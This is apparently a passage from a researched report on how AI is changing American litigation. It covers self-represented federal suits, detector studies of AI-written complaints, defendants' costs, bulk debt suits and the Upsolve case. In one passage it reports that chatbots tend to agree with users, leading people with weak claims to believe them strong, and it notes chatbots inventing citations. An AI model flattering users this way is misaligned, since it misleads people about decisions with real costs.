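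Both predictions depend on trials becoming cheaper. In the basic contest model they don't, because each side responds to the lower price of legal work by buying more of it and still spends J/4. The parties would then have as much reason to settle as before. So the more of the savings an arms race uses up, the smaller the increase in trials should be. Small, simple cases seem more likely to produce extra trials, since the parties can run out of useful work to buy.

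Thompson also predicts that AI will change the mix of cases. AI helps lawyers write contracts that cover more of the things that could go wrong, which should prevent some disputes. But if disputes become cheaper to resolve in court, people have less reason to write a careful contract. Thompson can't say which effect is larger overall. He expects fewer suits in commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where a gap in a contract can be very expensive, and more in markets for ordinary consumer goods.

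People injured in an accident usually have no contract with the person who hurt them. Cheaper legal work therefore affects tort law, which covers such injuries, only by making litigation cheaper, and Thompson predicts that tort suits will rise. If he is right, many of the new accusers will be one-shot litigants, and many of their opponents will have an insurer to defend them. The effect on the courts as a whole could still be small. In the 2019 figures he cites, torts made up 2 per cent of new cases in state courts, compared with 17 per cent for contract disputes, so doubling the number of tort suits would add only about 2 per cent to the total.

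### Merit, stakes, risk and reputation

In the basic contest model, equal effort gives each side an even chance of winning, whether the claim is honest or invented. In Katz's version, the merits can favour one side. Suppose a strong $20,000 claim wins 80 per cent of the time when both sides work equally hard, and a weak one wins 20 per cent of the time. If both sides pay the same price for effort, a contested suit is worth $12,800 with the strong claim and $800 with the weak one, before the cost of filing. If filing costs $5,000, only the person with the strong claim sues. If it costs $500, both sue, and the success rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, even though nobody with a good claim is worse off.

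When answering a claim is cheap, people with weak defences also contest it. Contesting the strong claim saves the accused only $800, so he defaults if an answer costs $1,500 and fights if it costs $100. If he fights, the accuser's expected gain falls from $20,000 to $12,800, although her claim is just as strong. Arbel similarly argues that the barriers that keep out accusers with good claims also keep out those who want to harass somebody. He doubts that anyone can confidently predict the net effect of removing them.

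The two sides may also have different amounts at stake. An insurer might treat a $20,000 claim as if it were worth $60,000, because the result will influence other cases. If both sides paid the same price for legal work, the insurer would spend $11,250 against the accuser's $3,750, and she would win a quarter of the time. The suit would be worth $1,250 to her before filing costs, compared with $5,000 if the insurer's stake equalled hers. Halving the price of legal work for both sides would change none of these figures. Katz sees this effect of unequal stakes as formal support for Galanter's argument that repeat players have a systematic advantage.

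The model also leaves out fear of a large loss. In the $20,000 contest with equal costs, the accused spends $5,000 and then has an even chance of losing another $20,000. His average loss is $15,000, but a household that couldn't survive losing $25,000 might pay $17,000 to settle. An insurer with thousands of similar cases can rely on the average. Making legal work cheaper for both sides doesn't reduce this difference, because most of the risk comes from the judgment rather than legal fees.

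Finally, a repeat player can use one case to influence later ones. Rosenberg and Shavell note that a company facing many nuisance suits may refuse to settle, even when fighting costs more, so that other accusers expect a fight. A debt buyer could use the same strategy as an accuser by pursuing every debtor who answers its lawsuit, which might discourage others from answering. AI makes both strategies cheaper, but a person who is in court only once gains nothing from a reputation for being tough.

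## Are people without lawyers suing more, and do they win?

People without lawyers are bringing far more cases in American federal courts than they did before ChatGPT. They also reach more settlements, but judges still dismiss most of their suits, and very few end in a judgment for them.

### The rise in federal lawsuits

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' petitions and organised mass claims. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed at about 11 per cent for almost two decades and was still 11.4 per cent in fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. It then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025.

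Nearly all of the growth comes from accusers:

| Who had no lawyer | Cases a year, 2015–2022 | Cases in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser only | 19,705 | 39,167 | +99% |
| Accused only | 4,650 | 3,896 | −16% |
| Both | 775 | 1,081 | +39% |

This is roughly what economics would predict when filing a complaint gets cheaper, because people with a grievance can choose whether to sue, while defendants don't choose to be sued. But federal courts hear few of the cases in which individuals are usually the accused, such as debt and eviction, so the small fall in the second row doesn't show that AI is useless to them.

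Most of the new self-represented accusers would probably not have sued otherwise, though some might have hired a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared about 2.8 million federal filings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suits by self-represented accusers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while cases with lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if the whole drop of 1,017 came from people who sued without a lawyer instead, it would account for less than half of the increase of 2,271.

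The growth was also still speeding up when the data ended. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, self-represented people brought 22.3 per cent of all the suits Cohen-Sasson counted.

### Which cases grew?

Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before AI was available. The "simple" group, where self-representation was more common, includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. The "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because a 50 per cent increase adds 15 percentage points to a share of 30 per cent but only 1.5 points to a share of 3 per cent. But Cohen-Sasson found almost no growth of any kind in intellectual property cases, where the share rose by 0.14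 points, compared with 7.4 points in civil rights cases (from 28.2 to 35.6 per cent).

The word "complex" is a little misleading, because the group also includes car accidents and federal wage claims. Only 3 per cent of car accident cases had a self-represented party, probably because lawyers readily take injury claims for a share of the money. The figure for wage claims was 5.6 per cent, perhaps because a losing employer has to pay the worker's lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of labour cases rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so AI has not yet brought many people like the housekeeper into federal court on their own. It seems to matter most where people have a grievance they can describe in writing and no lawyer wants the case.

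Zhang and colleagues found no increase in filings in California's small claims courts, which fits this explanation. Lawyers are not allowed to appear there and the complaint is a one-page form, so AI saves very little drafting.

Growth was most extreme in Vermont, where self-represented people used to bring about 45 federal cases a year and brought 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new accusers were immigrants who wanted a judge to order the federal immigration agency to decide applications it had left waiting, some for two years or more. They chose Vermont because its federal court is small and quick, and they shared instructions online. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit guide by someone who knew nothing about law, had Microsoft's Copilot draft the suit, and then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to improve it. Vermont is too small to explain the national trend, since leaving it out lowers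 the self-represented share by half a percentage point at most.

### How many complaints did AI help to write?

Filing counts can't show whether anyone used AI, so researchers have also examined the complaints themselves. Shah and Levy took 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, by people with and without lawyers, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. After that the share rose every year:

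| Year | Complaints that Pangram flagged |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% |

Lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the documents in the archive that Shah and Levy used, so it contains too few complaints by self-represented people. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of complaints written with AI is higher than the share in the archive.

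Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints from self-represented people, all about civil rights or claims under various federal statutes. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if it scored highly on a combination of three features: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate. That left 13.9 per cent of complaints in the writer's own format and 4.3 per cent of those on a standard court form.

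A single figure of this kind is weak evidence, as a November 2026 study of state courts shows. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. These may include the score a text must reach to count as AI-written. Legal documents are especially difficult to classify because they use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages, which gives a detector less evidence.

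The Stanford researchers needed examples that AI had certainly helped to write, and found them in Charlotin's database of filings with fake citations. They adjusted the detectors using nearly 1,000 of these filings and a set of comparison documents. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like the filings with fake citations than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

On this measure, the share of complaints in Santa Clara that were AI-assisted rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The figure for San Francisco is similar, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Both figures exclude debt collection. Among self-represented people in Santa Clara, the share rose much more steeply, from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil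 Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints showed signs of AI.

This method is better than guessing a setting, but it could miss complaints by careful AI users. Somebody who leaves invented cases in a complaint has probably pasted in a chatbot's draft without much editing, and a careful user's complaint may look quite different. Santa Clara County also contains much of Silicon Valley, where people may have started using AI earlier than elsewhere.

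### Could something else explain the rise?

Shah and Levy admit that they can't prove AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to the same tools at about the same time. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still attribute too much of the increase to AI and ignore older reasons why people go to court without lawyers.

One of these is financial hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025, and more people on low incomes were falling behind on their payments. People who fall behind get sued, and they can't afford a lawyer. Hardship would therefore explain an increase in self-represented defendants, but in federal court their number fell.

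Hardship does not seem to be the main reason more people are suing without a lawyer. If it were, cases with lawyers should have fallen by about as much as self-represented ones rose, but they fell by less than half as much. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented accusers with a fee waiver dropped from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Applying those shares to the quarterly averages gives a rise of about 31 per cent in suits with a waiver and about 72 per cent in suits without one. Poor people are suing more often, but people who can pay the fee account for most of the growth.

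Georgetown Law also reports that the self-represented share rose from 10 to 14 per cent in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Zhang and colleagues, who exclude one district with a very large number of mass claims, found that the share never exceeded 12.1 per cent between 2005 and 2022. By either count, the increase after 2008 was smaller than the recent one.

The critique's second explanation fits the pattern better. By October 2025 the federal consumer finance agency had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department had frozen new civil rights cases. People the government might once have helped could decide to sue on their own. That would add accusers without lawyers, but not defendants without lawyers, and many of the new accusers would be in civil rights, where growth has been strong.

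The government's retreat from enforcement can't explain the first 3.1 points of the rise in the self-represented share, which came in the year to the end of September 2024, before the new administration took office in January 2025. It might explain some of the 2.3-point rise that followed.

Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI by using prisoners as a comparison group. Prisoners sue in the same federal courts, usually without a lawyer, but presumably have much less access to chatbots. Compared with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, the self-represented share of other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison rules out causes that affect both groups, such as a change in how a court records its cases, but not household debt or weaker consumer protection, which mostly affect people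 outside prison.

Georgetown Law's third objection is that AI detectors are unreliable. Shah and Levy chose Pangram because it had low error rates in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), but Georgetown Law notes that this comparison didn't include legal documents. Detectors also wrongly flag people who learned English as a second language more often than native speakers. The Stanford results support the general worry, since Pangram either failed on legal filings or needed a lot of adjustment. However, Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI, so its failures on legal filings may be more likely to involve missing AI text. Detector errors also don't affect the filing counts, which don't rely on a detector.

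AI is probably the main cause of the rise, at least up to late 2024. It explains why the number of accusers without lawyers grew while the number of accused without lawyers did not. It also explains why filings grew strongly where a complaint takes some writing, but not where people fill in a one-page form. How much AI contributed to the further jump in 2025 is much less certain.

### How the cases ended

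Measuring the results of recent cases is harder than counting them, because many are still open. Shah and Levy give an example in which half of all cases last six months and the other half last 18, so the average is a year. Among cases filed less than a year ago, only the short ones can have ended, so the finished cases average six months and the courts appear to have doubled their speed.

To avoid this mistake, Shah and Levy looked only at what happened in the first 180 days of each case. They dropped every case that was less than 180 days old when their data ended on 31 December 2025. This gave a case from 2017 and a case from early 2025 the same amount of time to finish. But it also left slow cases, including nearly all that go to trial, out of the results.

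Self-represented cases ended no faster or slower than before. About 2,000 a quarter used to end within 180 days, and by the spring of 2025 more than 4,000 did. The mix of results hardly changed:

| How self-represented cases ended within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
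| Self-represented party won a judgment | under 1% | under 1% |

Because the total doubled, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500.

Georgetown Law sees the drop in losses as a possible sign that self-represented people are doing better, but it may instead reflect a fall in the share of them who are accused. Before AI, accused people without lawyers made up 19 per cent of the cases in which one or both sides lacked a lawyer. In 2025 they made up 9 per cent. An accused person can lose by default within weeks, so this fall could lower the loss rate even if nobody's case had improved.

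The win rate also misses some successes. Six months is rarely long enough to reach a trial, so some accusers will win later. Others can get what they wanted without winning a judgment. If the immigration agency responds to a suit in Vermont by finally deciding the application, the judge has nothing left to order, and the case may be dismissed even though the applicant got the decision she sued for.

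The number of docket entries per case has also risen, especially in self-represented cases. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to cases in the 54 federal districts with complete records. The average self-represented case had 16.9 entries in its first 180 days before AI and 23.3 in the spring of 2025, a rise of 38 per cent. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides rose 23 per cent, from 18.2 to 22.5. The growth in self-represented cases was almost entirely in the "simple" group.

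This looks a lot like the arms race that Curl and colleagues predicted, with more work on each case and similar results. But an entry can come from the accuser, the accused or the judge, and these averages don't separate them, so they can't show whether the accused is replying to many motions or filing many.

### Do AI-written complaints do worse?

Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging for people who use AI. Complaints with the AI-like style had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet among the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the AI-flagged ones and 53.6 per cent of the rest. The AI-flagged cases also tended to end earlier, with about 48 per cent over before the accused had answered the complaint, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

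When a judge decided for one side, the accuser won 6.4 per cent of the AI-flagged cases and 8.4 per cent of the others. The AI group had only 47 such judgments, far too few to say that AI made any difference.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why more polished complaints might fail more often. A federal judge asks whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at adding citations than at finding out what happened to the person using it. Easier drafting may also attract people with weaker claims. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak case may end up believing it is strong.

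Shah and Levy, by contrast, see little sign that the quality of cases has changed. The two papers' findings conflict less than they appear to, because the papers make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI. Cohen-Sasson compares two groups of recent complaints within two areas of law, and leaves out complaints on court forms. If AI wrote 14 per cent of complaints and judges dismissed those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about one point. Shah and Levy found a rise of about three points and reasonably called the pattern stable.

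The win rates are also compatible. Shah and Levy's figure of under 1 per cent is a share of all cases that ended, including settlements and dismissals. If they had counted only judgments, as Cohen-Sasson does, self-represented parties would have won up to about 7 per cent.

Cohen-Sasson's gap may also exaggerate the harm, for two reasons. The first is that some cases are unfinished, which Cohen-Sasson acknowledges but doesn't correct for as Shah and Levy do. AI use has grown quickly, so the AI-flagged complaints are probably newer on average. The new cases that have already ended are the ones that ended quickly, often by dismissal.

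The other reason is that many people in the comparison group probably used AI too. If the Stanford estimate of 72 per cent is even roughly right for one county in 2026, a style test that picks out 14 per cent of federal complaints must be missing many AI users. It may mostly catch people who filed a chatbot's draft unchanged. The higher dismissal rate would then be evidence that careless use is risky, but it would be little evidence about people who used AI to organise their facts and then wrote the complaint themselves.

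### What the suits cost the accused

The accused has to pay for a response even when the suit fails. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a Bloomberg Law article drawing on accounts from defence lawyers, Roy Strom (2026) reports that the law firm Fisher Phillips found a 49 per cent rise in self-represented employment suits in 2025. Another firm, Seyfarth Shaw, counted 69 per cent more self-represented suits under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination, in the first nine months of that year than in the year before.

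Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips, estimated that these cases cost an employer 10 to 15 per cent more to defend than a typical employment claim. The accusers demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. Most of the extra expense comes from the number of suits. If self-represented cases used to cost the same as any other, a 49 per cent rise in their number and a 10 to 15 per cent rise in the cost of each would raise employers' total bill for them by 64 to 71 per cent.

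Minh Vu, who defends disability discrimination cases at Seyfarth Shaw, told Strom that her opponents sometimes replied to a filing within an hour. A self-represented person with a chatbot can contest everything, whereas a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has to consider whether a motion is worth the time. The company being sued pays its own lawyers by the hour to read the filings.

This changes the bargaining that Rosenberg and Shavell described, because a more expensive defence raises what the accused will pay to end a weak case. The accuser's threat to continue is also easier to believe if continuing costs her almost nothing. Some of the extra settlements that Shah and Levy found may be payments for good claims, and others may be payments to end nuisance suits, but court records don't show which are which.

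Winning may not help the accused much either. One man sued the companies that run the internet's address system for the rights to names such as "a.com". Their lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for dealing with his fake citations and repeated motions. The judge awarded them about $66,000, the largest such penalty in Charlotin's database at the time, and the man appealed.

Mortgage servicers, which collect home loan payments and handle foreclosures, report similar trouble. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), their lawyers describe a wave of self-represented suits with made-up citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess every such suit early and consistently to control costs. A national company can set up a routine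 like that, but a landlord with two flats can't spread the cost over many cases and may find a single suit very expensive.

All of these accounts come from lawyers who defend companies and have a reason to tell clients that the problem is serious. Nobody has published a proper comparison of defence bills before and after AI.

Government agencies may be in a worse position than companies. Shah and Levy worry that the cost of filing a suit has fallen but an agency's cost of responding hasn't, so unanswered suits could pile up. Agencies can use AI too, but they tend to adopt new tools slowly. In the Vermont cases, the agency could also easily end the suits by deciding the applications.

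### Britain and Australia

Cheap drafting could matter even more in British employment tribunals than in American federal courts. Workers have paid no fee to bring a tribunal claim since the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017. A worker who writes the claim with AI therefore spends almost no money, while the employer usually has to pay its own lawyers even if it wins. A rise in tribunal claims wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because redundancies and new employment rights also lead to claims.

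Australia's Federal Court has counted 861 proceedings involving self-represented people, up 80 per cent from 477. The increase is close to that in American federal courts, but the Australian court doesn't link it to AI.

### Is it a gain to sue and lose?

Many more accusers get into court, which is a clear gain for them, but they aren't winning a larger share of their cases. Whether they are better off overall depends mostly on the settlements.

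About 2,000 more self-represented cases end within 180 days each quarter than before AI, and about 510 more settle, or roughly one for every four additional cases. Each suit costs $420 for the filing fee and the AI, or about $1,680 per additional settlement. Not counting their time, the new accusers gain money as a group if the average settlement is worth more than that. This seems likely in employment and housing disputes, but settlement amounts are private.

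Results vary widely around the average. One of the four people gets some money or a promise. The other three mostly lose the fee and many evenings of work, and some lose the right to bring the same claim again with a lawyer. A few do even worse because a judge fines them over things a chatbot made up. People who value having a judge consider their complaint may still feel that suing was worth it, and Cohen-Sasson rightly counts being heard as a real benefit.

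For the accused, the change is almost entirely a loss. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 hours to get a suit dismissed or settled. At Arbel's average rate of $292 an hour, four suits cost the accused $23,360, plus whatever they pay in the one that settles. Unless that settlement exceeds $23,360, more of the money goes to defence lawyers than to the person who sued. AI may reduce those 20 hours, but the rising number of docket entries suggests it hasn't yet.

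So accusers gain modestly and unevenly from filing more suits without winning more, and the extra suits cost the accused more than the accusers receive. The gain goes mainly to newcomers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared there before, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Many of the newcomers are suing employers, mortgage servicers and government agencies, which go to court regularly. The poorest accusers have gained less than those who can afford the filing fee.

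## Does AI help people who are sued for debt?

So far AI has done little for people sued for debt, mainly because most of them never respond to the lawsuit. Debt cases are the most common civil suits in American state courts, according to the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom. The companies that file these suits had automated much of the work long before language models existed.

### How a bulk debt suit works

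When a borrower stops paying, the bank may write off the debt as a loss and sell it in a batch with thousands of others. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, Encore Capital Group, the largest American debt buyer, pays far less for these debts than the borrowers owe. Before bidding, it uses statistical models to estimate how much each person will pay, based on the account and credit bureau data. After buying the debts, it sends letters, makes calls and offers payment plans, but leaves alone the people who seem unable to pay anything.

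If somebody doesn't respond but seems able to pay, the company considers suing. Scorecards help it choose whom to sue, and a lawyer makes the final decision. Outside law firms generally take a share of what they collect, so a failed suit costs the company little in lawyers' fees.

A debt buyer can use software to fill in a template complaint with the defendant's name, address and balance. A process server takes the papers to the address on file, which may be years old. If the defendant doesn't answer the complaint, the debt buyer asks for a default judgment. It can then seek garnishment, an order that makes an employer or bank hand over part of the defendant's wages or savings.

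Elstein (2018), in *Debt-Collection Lawsuits Are Roaring Back*, describes how this happened to Esther Roman, a 60-year-old grandmother in Brooklyn. One week she noticed that her $300 pay was $27.99 short. Somebody had sued her over an old credit-card bill, and more than ten years earlier a process server had taken the papers to an address half a mile from her home. He reported that a male relative had accepted them.

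A typical garnishment took about 11 per cent of a worker's gross pay for five months, according to payroll records from 2014 to 2019 described by The Journalist's Resource. The debt can also grow after the judgment. Massachusetts adds 12 per cent interest a year, or $360 on a judgment of $3,000.

### How many people lose without answering?

Aneja, Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *More Paper in California*, studied 1.6 million cases from 16 counties. Only 8 per cent of the accused responded. Default rates vary a good deal between states, as figures from Juneau Independent, Debt Collection Lab's *Missouri* and GBH News (2026) show:

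| State | Years | Accused who responded | Cases ending in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2011–2020 | 8% | 49% |
| Oregon | 2017–2023 | 4% | almost 70% |
| Missouri | 2022–2024 | not given | 39% |
| Massachusetts | 2025 | not given | 56% |

In California, about 92 per cent of people sued for debt didn't respond, but only 49 per cent lost by default. Many of the others probably settled, or the creditor dropped the case. Courts very rarely rule for the debtor.

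People fail to respond to debt lawsuits for many reasons. According to GBH News, some never receive the papers, some are afraid, and some can't take time off work or find child care. Others don't recognise the company that is suing them, because they borrowed from a bank and a debt buyer now owns the debt. Many states also require a formal written answer within a short deadline, and some charge hundreds of dollars to file it.

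A chatbot can explain who the debt buyer is and draft the defendant's answer to the lawsuit, but it can't deliver a missing summons, pay the fee or look after a child during the hearing. In Massachusetts the share of cases ending in default rose in 2025, when anyone with a phone could use a chatbot for free. More people might have defaulted without AI, but it clearly hasn't solved the problem.

### Did AI cause the rise in debt suits?

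Debt suits are rising quickly. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts*, published in July 2026, reports that St. Louis County, Missouri, had almost twice as many in 2025 as in 2019. Suffolk County, which includes Boston, had 68 per cent more. In four states with suitable data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many suits as in 2019 and brought 23 per cent of all debt suits.

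Massachusetts had 146,000 debt cases in 2025, over 60 per cent more than two years earlier. Nine companies filed more than three-quarters of them. Preliminary figures in the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* show a similar trend in a dozen states and territories. Suits by sellers in those places, most of them about unpaid debts, rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025.

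Long before ChatGPT, companies were producing debt suits in bulk from purchased data, much of which was out of date or wrong. Curl and colleagues note that debt suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. The Nation's *How Debt Collectors Ruin Lives* cites a study of 180,177 cases filed in New York City in 2007, in which fewer than 9 per cent of the people sued came to court.

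Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told The Journalist's Resource that courts have no way to track how much AI has added to debt filings, because a clerk can't see how a law firm wrote a complaint. She said she would be surprised if the firms weren't using AI for first drafts.

There is better evidence that technology in general has made smaller debts worth suing over. In The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), Engstrom says that debt buyers can now analyse large batches of accounts cheaply enough to profit from small balances. Hoodline's *Debt Collector Swamps St. Louis Courts With Pocket-Change Lawsuits* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of local reporting, describes an LVNV suit against a woman over $507, more than half of it interest and late fees. She agreed to pay $30 a month.

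For a debt buyer, choosing the right people to sue probably matters more than writing the complaint cheaply. Suppose each suit costs the buyer $125 in court and delivery fees and $25 in paperwork, and the buyer collects 30 per cent of the average balance it sues over. It breaks even on a debt of $500. What it paid for the debt doesn't matter, because that money is already spent. If AI cuts the paperwork to $5, the break-even debt falls to about $433. If better data instead raises the share collected to 40 per cent and the paperwork still costs $25, the break-even debt falls to $375.

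The supply of unpaid debt has also grown. Encore's spending on American debts rose from $409 million in 2021 to $815 million in 2023 and $1,174 million in 2025. Its subsidiary Midland filed over 70 per cent more suits in Massachusetts in 2025 than in 2023. Since the company sues only after letters and calls have failed, the debts it bought in the earlier years could explain the whole increase in suits without AI.

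Suing brings in a lot of money. PRA Group, a rival debt buyer, collected $483 million through American courts in 2025, according to MarketBeat. That was 28 per cent more than in 2024 and almost half of its main American collections.

### What a debtor has to write

An answer to a debt suit can be very short, since the debtor only has to admit or deny each statement and list any defences. New York provides a one-page form with boxes to tick. Curl and colleagues point out that even this form can be confusing, because one box asks whether the debtor wants to raise "laches", the defence that the accuser waited unreasonably long to sue and that the delay harmed the debtor.

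*Debt Defense* (2026), a leaflet from the legal aid organisation Legal Services of Eastern Missouri, lists the common defences. The company may have sued the wrong person or asked for the wrong amount. The debt may be too old, since each state sets a time limit for suing. The debt buyer may be unable to prove that it owns the debt, especially if several companies have bought and sold it. The process server may not have delivered the papers properly. The debtor can also refuse to settle and make the company prove its case at trial.

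The leaflet doesn't give success rates for each defence, but missing proof is common. Researchers at the Debt Collection Lab checked 88 suits by debt buyers in Connecticut and found none with all the documents that state law required. The debt buyers still won most of them by default.

Serious defects are less common. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues), a second version of the paper on the trial with law students, examined 100 default judgments that debt buyers had won in a California court. In 37 cases, the papers contained errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment. In four, the judgment should have been smaller, and in another four there should have been no judgment, for example because the debt was too old. Because the sample is small, the true share of cases that should have had no judgment could plausibly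 be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent.

Even a debtor who owes the money can gain by answering the lawsuit. The company then has to find its records and perhaps send a lawyer to a hearing, which may cost more than a small debt is worth. A cheap answer can therefore make a profitable suit unprofitable, as in the earlier example of the $3,000 claim.

Debtors can get help with their answer to the lawsuit from a general chatbot or a paid service such as SoloSuit. AI's tendency to concede points is a particular risk here, because a debtor who admits the debt by mistake may lose the case.

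Legal help seems to work. Legal Examiner's *Study* reports Pew's finding that debtors with lawyers tend to get better results. It's unclear how much of the difference is due to the lawyers, since people who find one may also be better organised or have stronger defences. Fewer than 4 per cent of people in debt cases have a lawyer, so even a much weaker form of help could be useful if it reached the rest.

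Some debtors use AI to sue debt collectors. Speakers at an industry event complained that self-represented people use it to write polished but baseless suits (AR Daily Digest, 2025). Suits against debt collectors are much less common than suits by creditors. JD Supra's *December 2025 Litigation Update* counts 4,534 suits in 2025 under the main federal law against abusive debt collection, while creditors filed about 32 times as many debt cases in Massachusetts alone.

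### Who is allowed to help?

Every American state restricts who may practise law. A person without a licence can usually explain what a legal term means, but may break the rules by telling a particular debtor which box to tick. In New York, giving that advice can be a crime even if it is free.

Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers to give this advice. One of them was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx. The volunteers would have helped people complete New York's one-page form but not represented them in court. Upsolve sued the state, arguing that the rules violated its right to free speech.

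In 2022 a federal judge, Paul Crotty, ruled that Upsolve would probably win and stopped the state from enforcing the rules against it. He applied "strict scrutiny", the hardest test for a law to pass, because he thought the rules restricted speech based on its content. The federal appeals court in New York cancelled his order in September 2025. Law360 reports that the court held that the rules don't count as restricting speech based on its content, and that judges should apply an easier test, "intermediate scrutiny".

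The case then went to another judge, Lewis Kaplan, who dismissed it on 5 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he found the state has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical legal help and that its rules are narrow enough. Upsolve appealed, and the appeal was pending in June 2026. The Supreme Court had declined to review the earlier decision. Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* supports Upsolve and objects that Kaplan ruled without any evidence about whether such advice harms anyone. Berry and Greenberg's *Upsolve v. James* (June 2026) also argues for Upsolve.

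Kaplan's worry is reasonable, because bad advice could make a debtor give up a good defence. But these debtors usually have no other advice, and an imperfect answer can do little harm to someone who would otherwise lose by default.

The case concerns human volunteers, and it isn't clear how the rules apply to AI. Curl and colleagues describe a disagreement between the New York bar association, which has warned that chatbots are close to breaking the rules, and researchers who compare chatbots to printed guides. In a pending Illinois case, an insurer argues that OpenAI practised law without a licence by producing legal documents for a woman who had already settled her claim. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that the insurer sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has a separate one that bans companies from providing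 legal services, so a ruling might leave much of the question open.

Despite this uncertainty, a debt buyer's lawyers can use AI to draft as many complaints as they are willing to sign, because they are licensed. But a charity that builds an AI tool to tell debtors which defence to choose risks a lawsuit or a prosecution. Debtors can still ask a general chatbot, but it may give a vaguer answer than a tool designed for New York's form.

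### Checking the suits that nobody answers

Even if Upsolve wins, its volunteers can help only people who look for help. In the California data, eight of every 100 people responded. If an excellent app doubled that number, 84 would still not respond. But a court receives every request for a default judgment, so a check at that point protects even people who never opened the court papers.

A 2014 California law shows that this can work. It requires debt buyers to attach documents to the complaint and provide sworn evidence before they can win by default. Aneja and colleagues compared suits over debts that had changed hands with suits by the original lenders, which the law didn't cover. The share of suits won by default fell by 7 percentage points for debts that had changed hands, relative to the original lenders' suits, although debtors were no more likely to respond.

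But somebody has to read the documents, and at Los Angeles Superior Court, staff review as many as 30,000 default requests a year. For each case, they have a few minutes to read about 55 pages and check roughly a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues found six serious defects in a second sample of 100 requests, and the court had not rejected any of those requests on those grounds.

The researchers worked with court staff to build their AI assistant for this job, and a person makes the final decision. To test it, they gave the law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some had the assistant. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three people who had reviewed the case separately.

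AI-supported review raised average accuracy from about 87 to 92 per cent, a large improvement that means roughly 40 per cent fewer errors, and reduced the average time by about a quarter. Pew Charitable Trusts report that it can cut errors by 53 per cent and time by 33 per cent, but these are the best statistically significant results on single requirements. The 53 per cent applies to checking how much the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and the 33 per cent to checking the date of the last payment.

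The assistant also helped debt buyers whose claims were sound. Students who used it wrongly rejected 9 per cent of the cases without the most serious defects, compared with 19 per cent for students without it. They caught 86 per cent of the cases with those defects, compared with 79 per cent.

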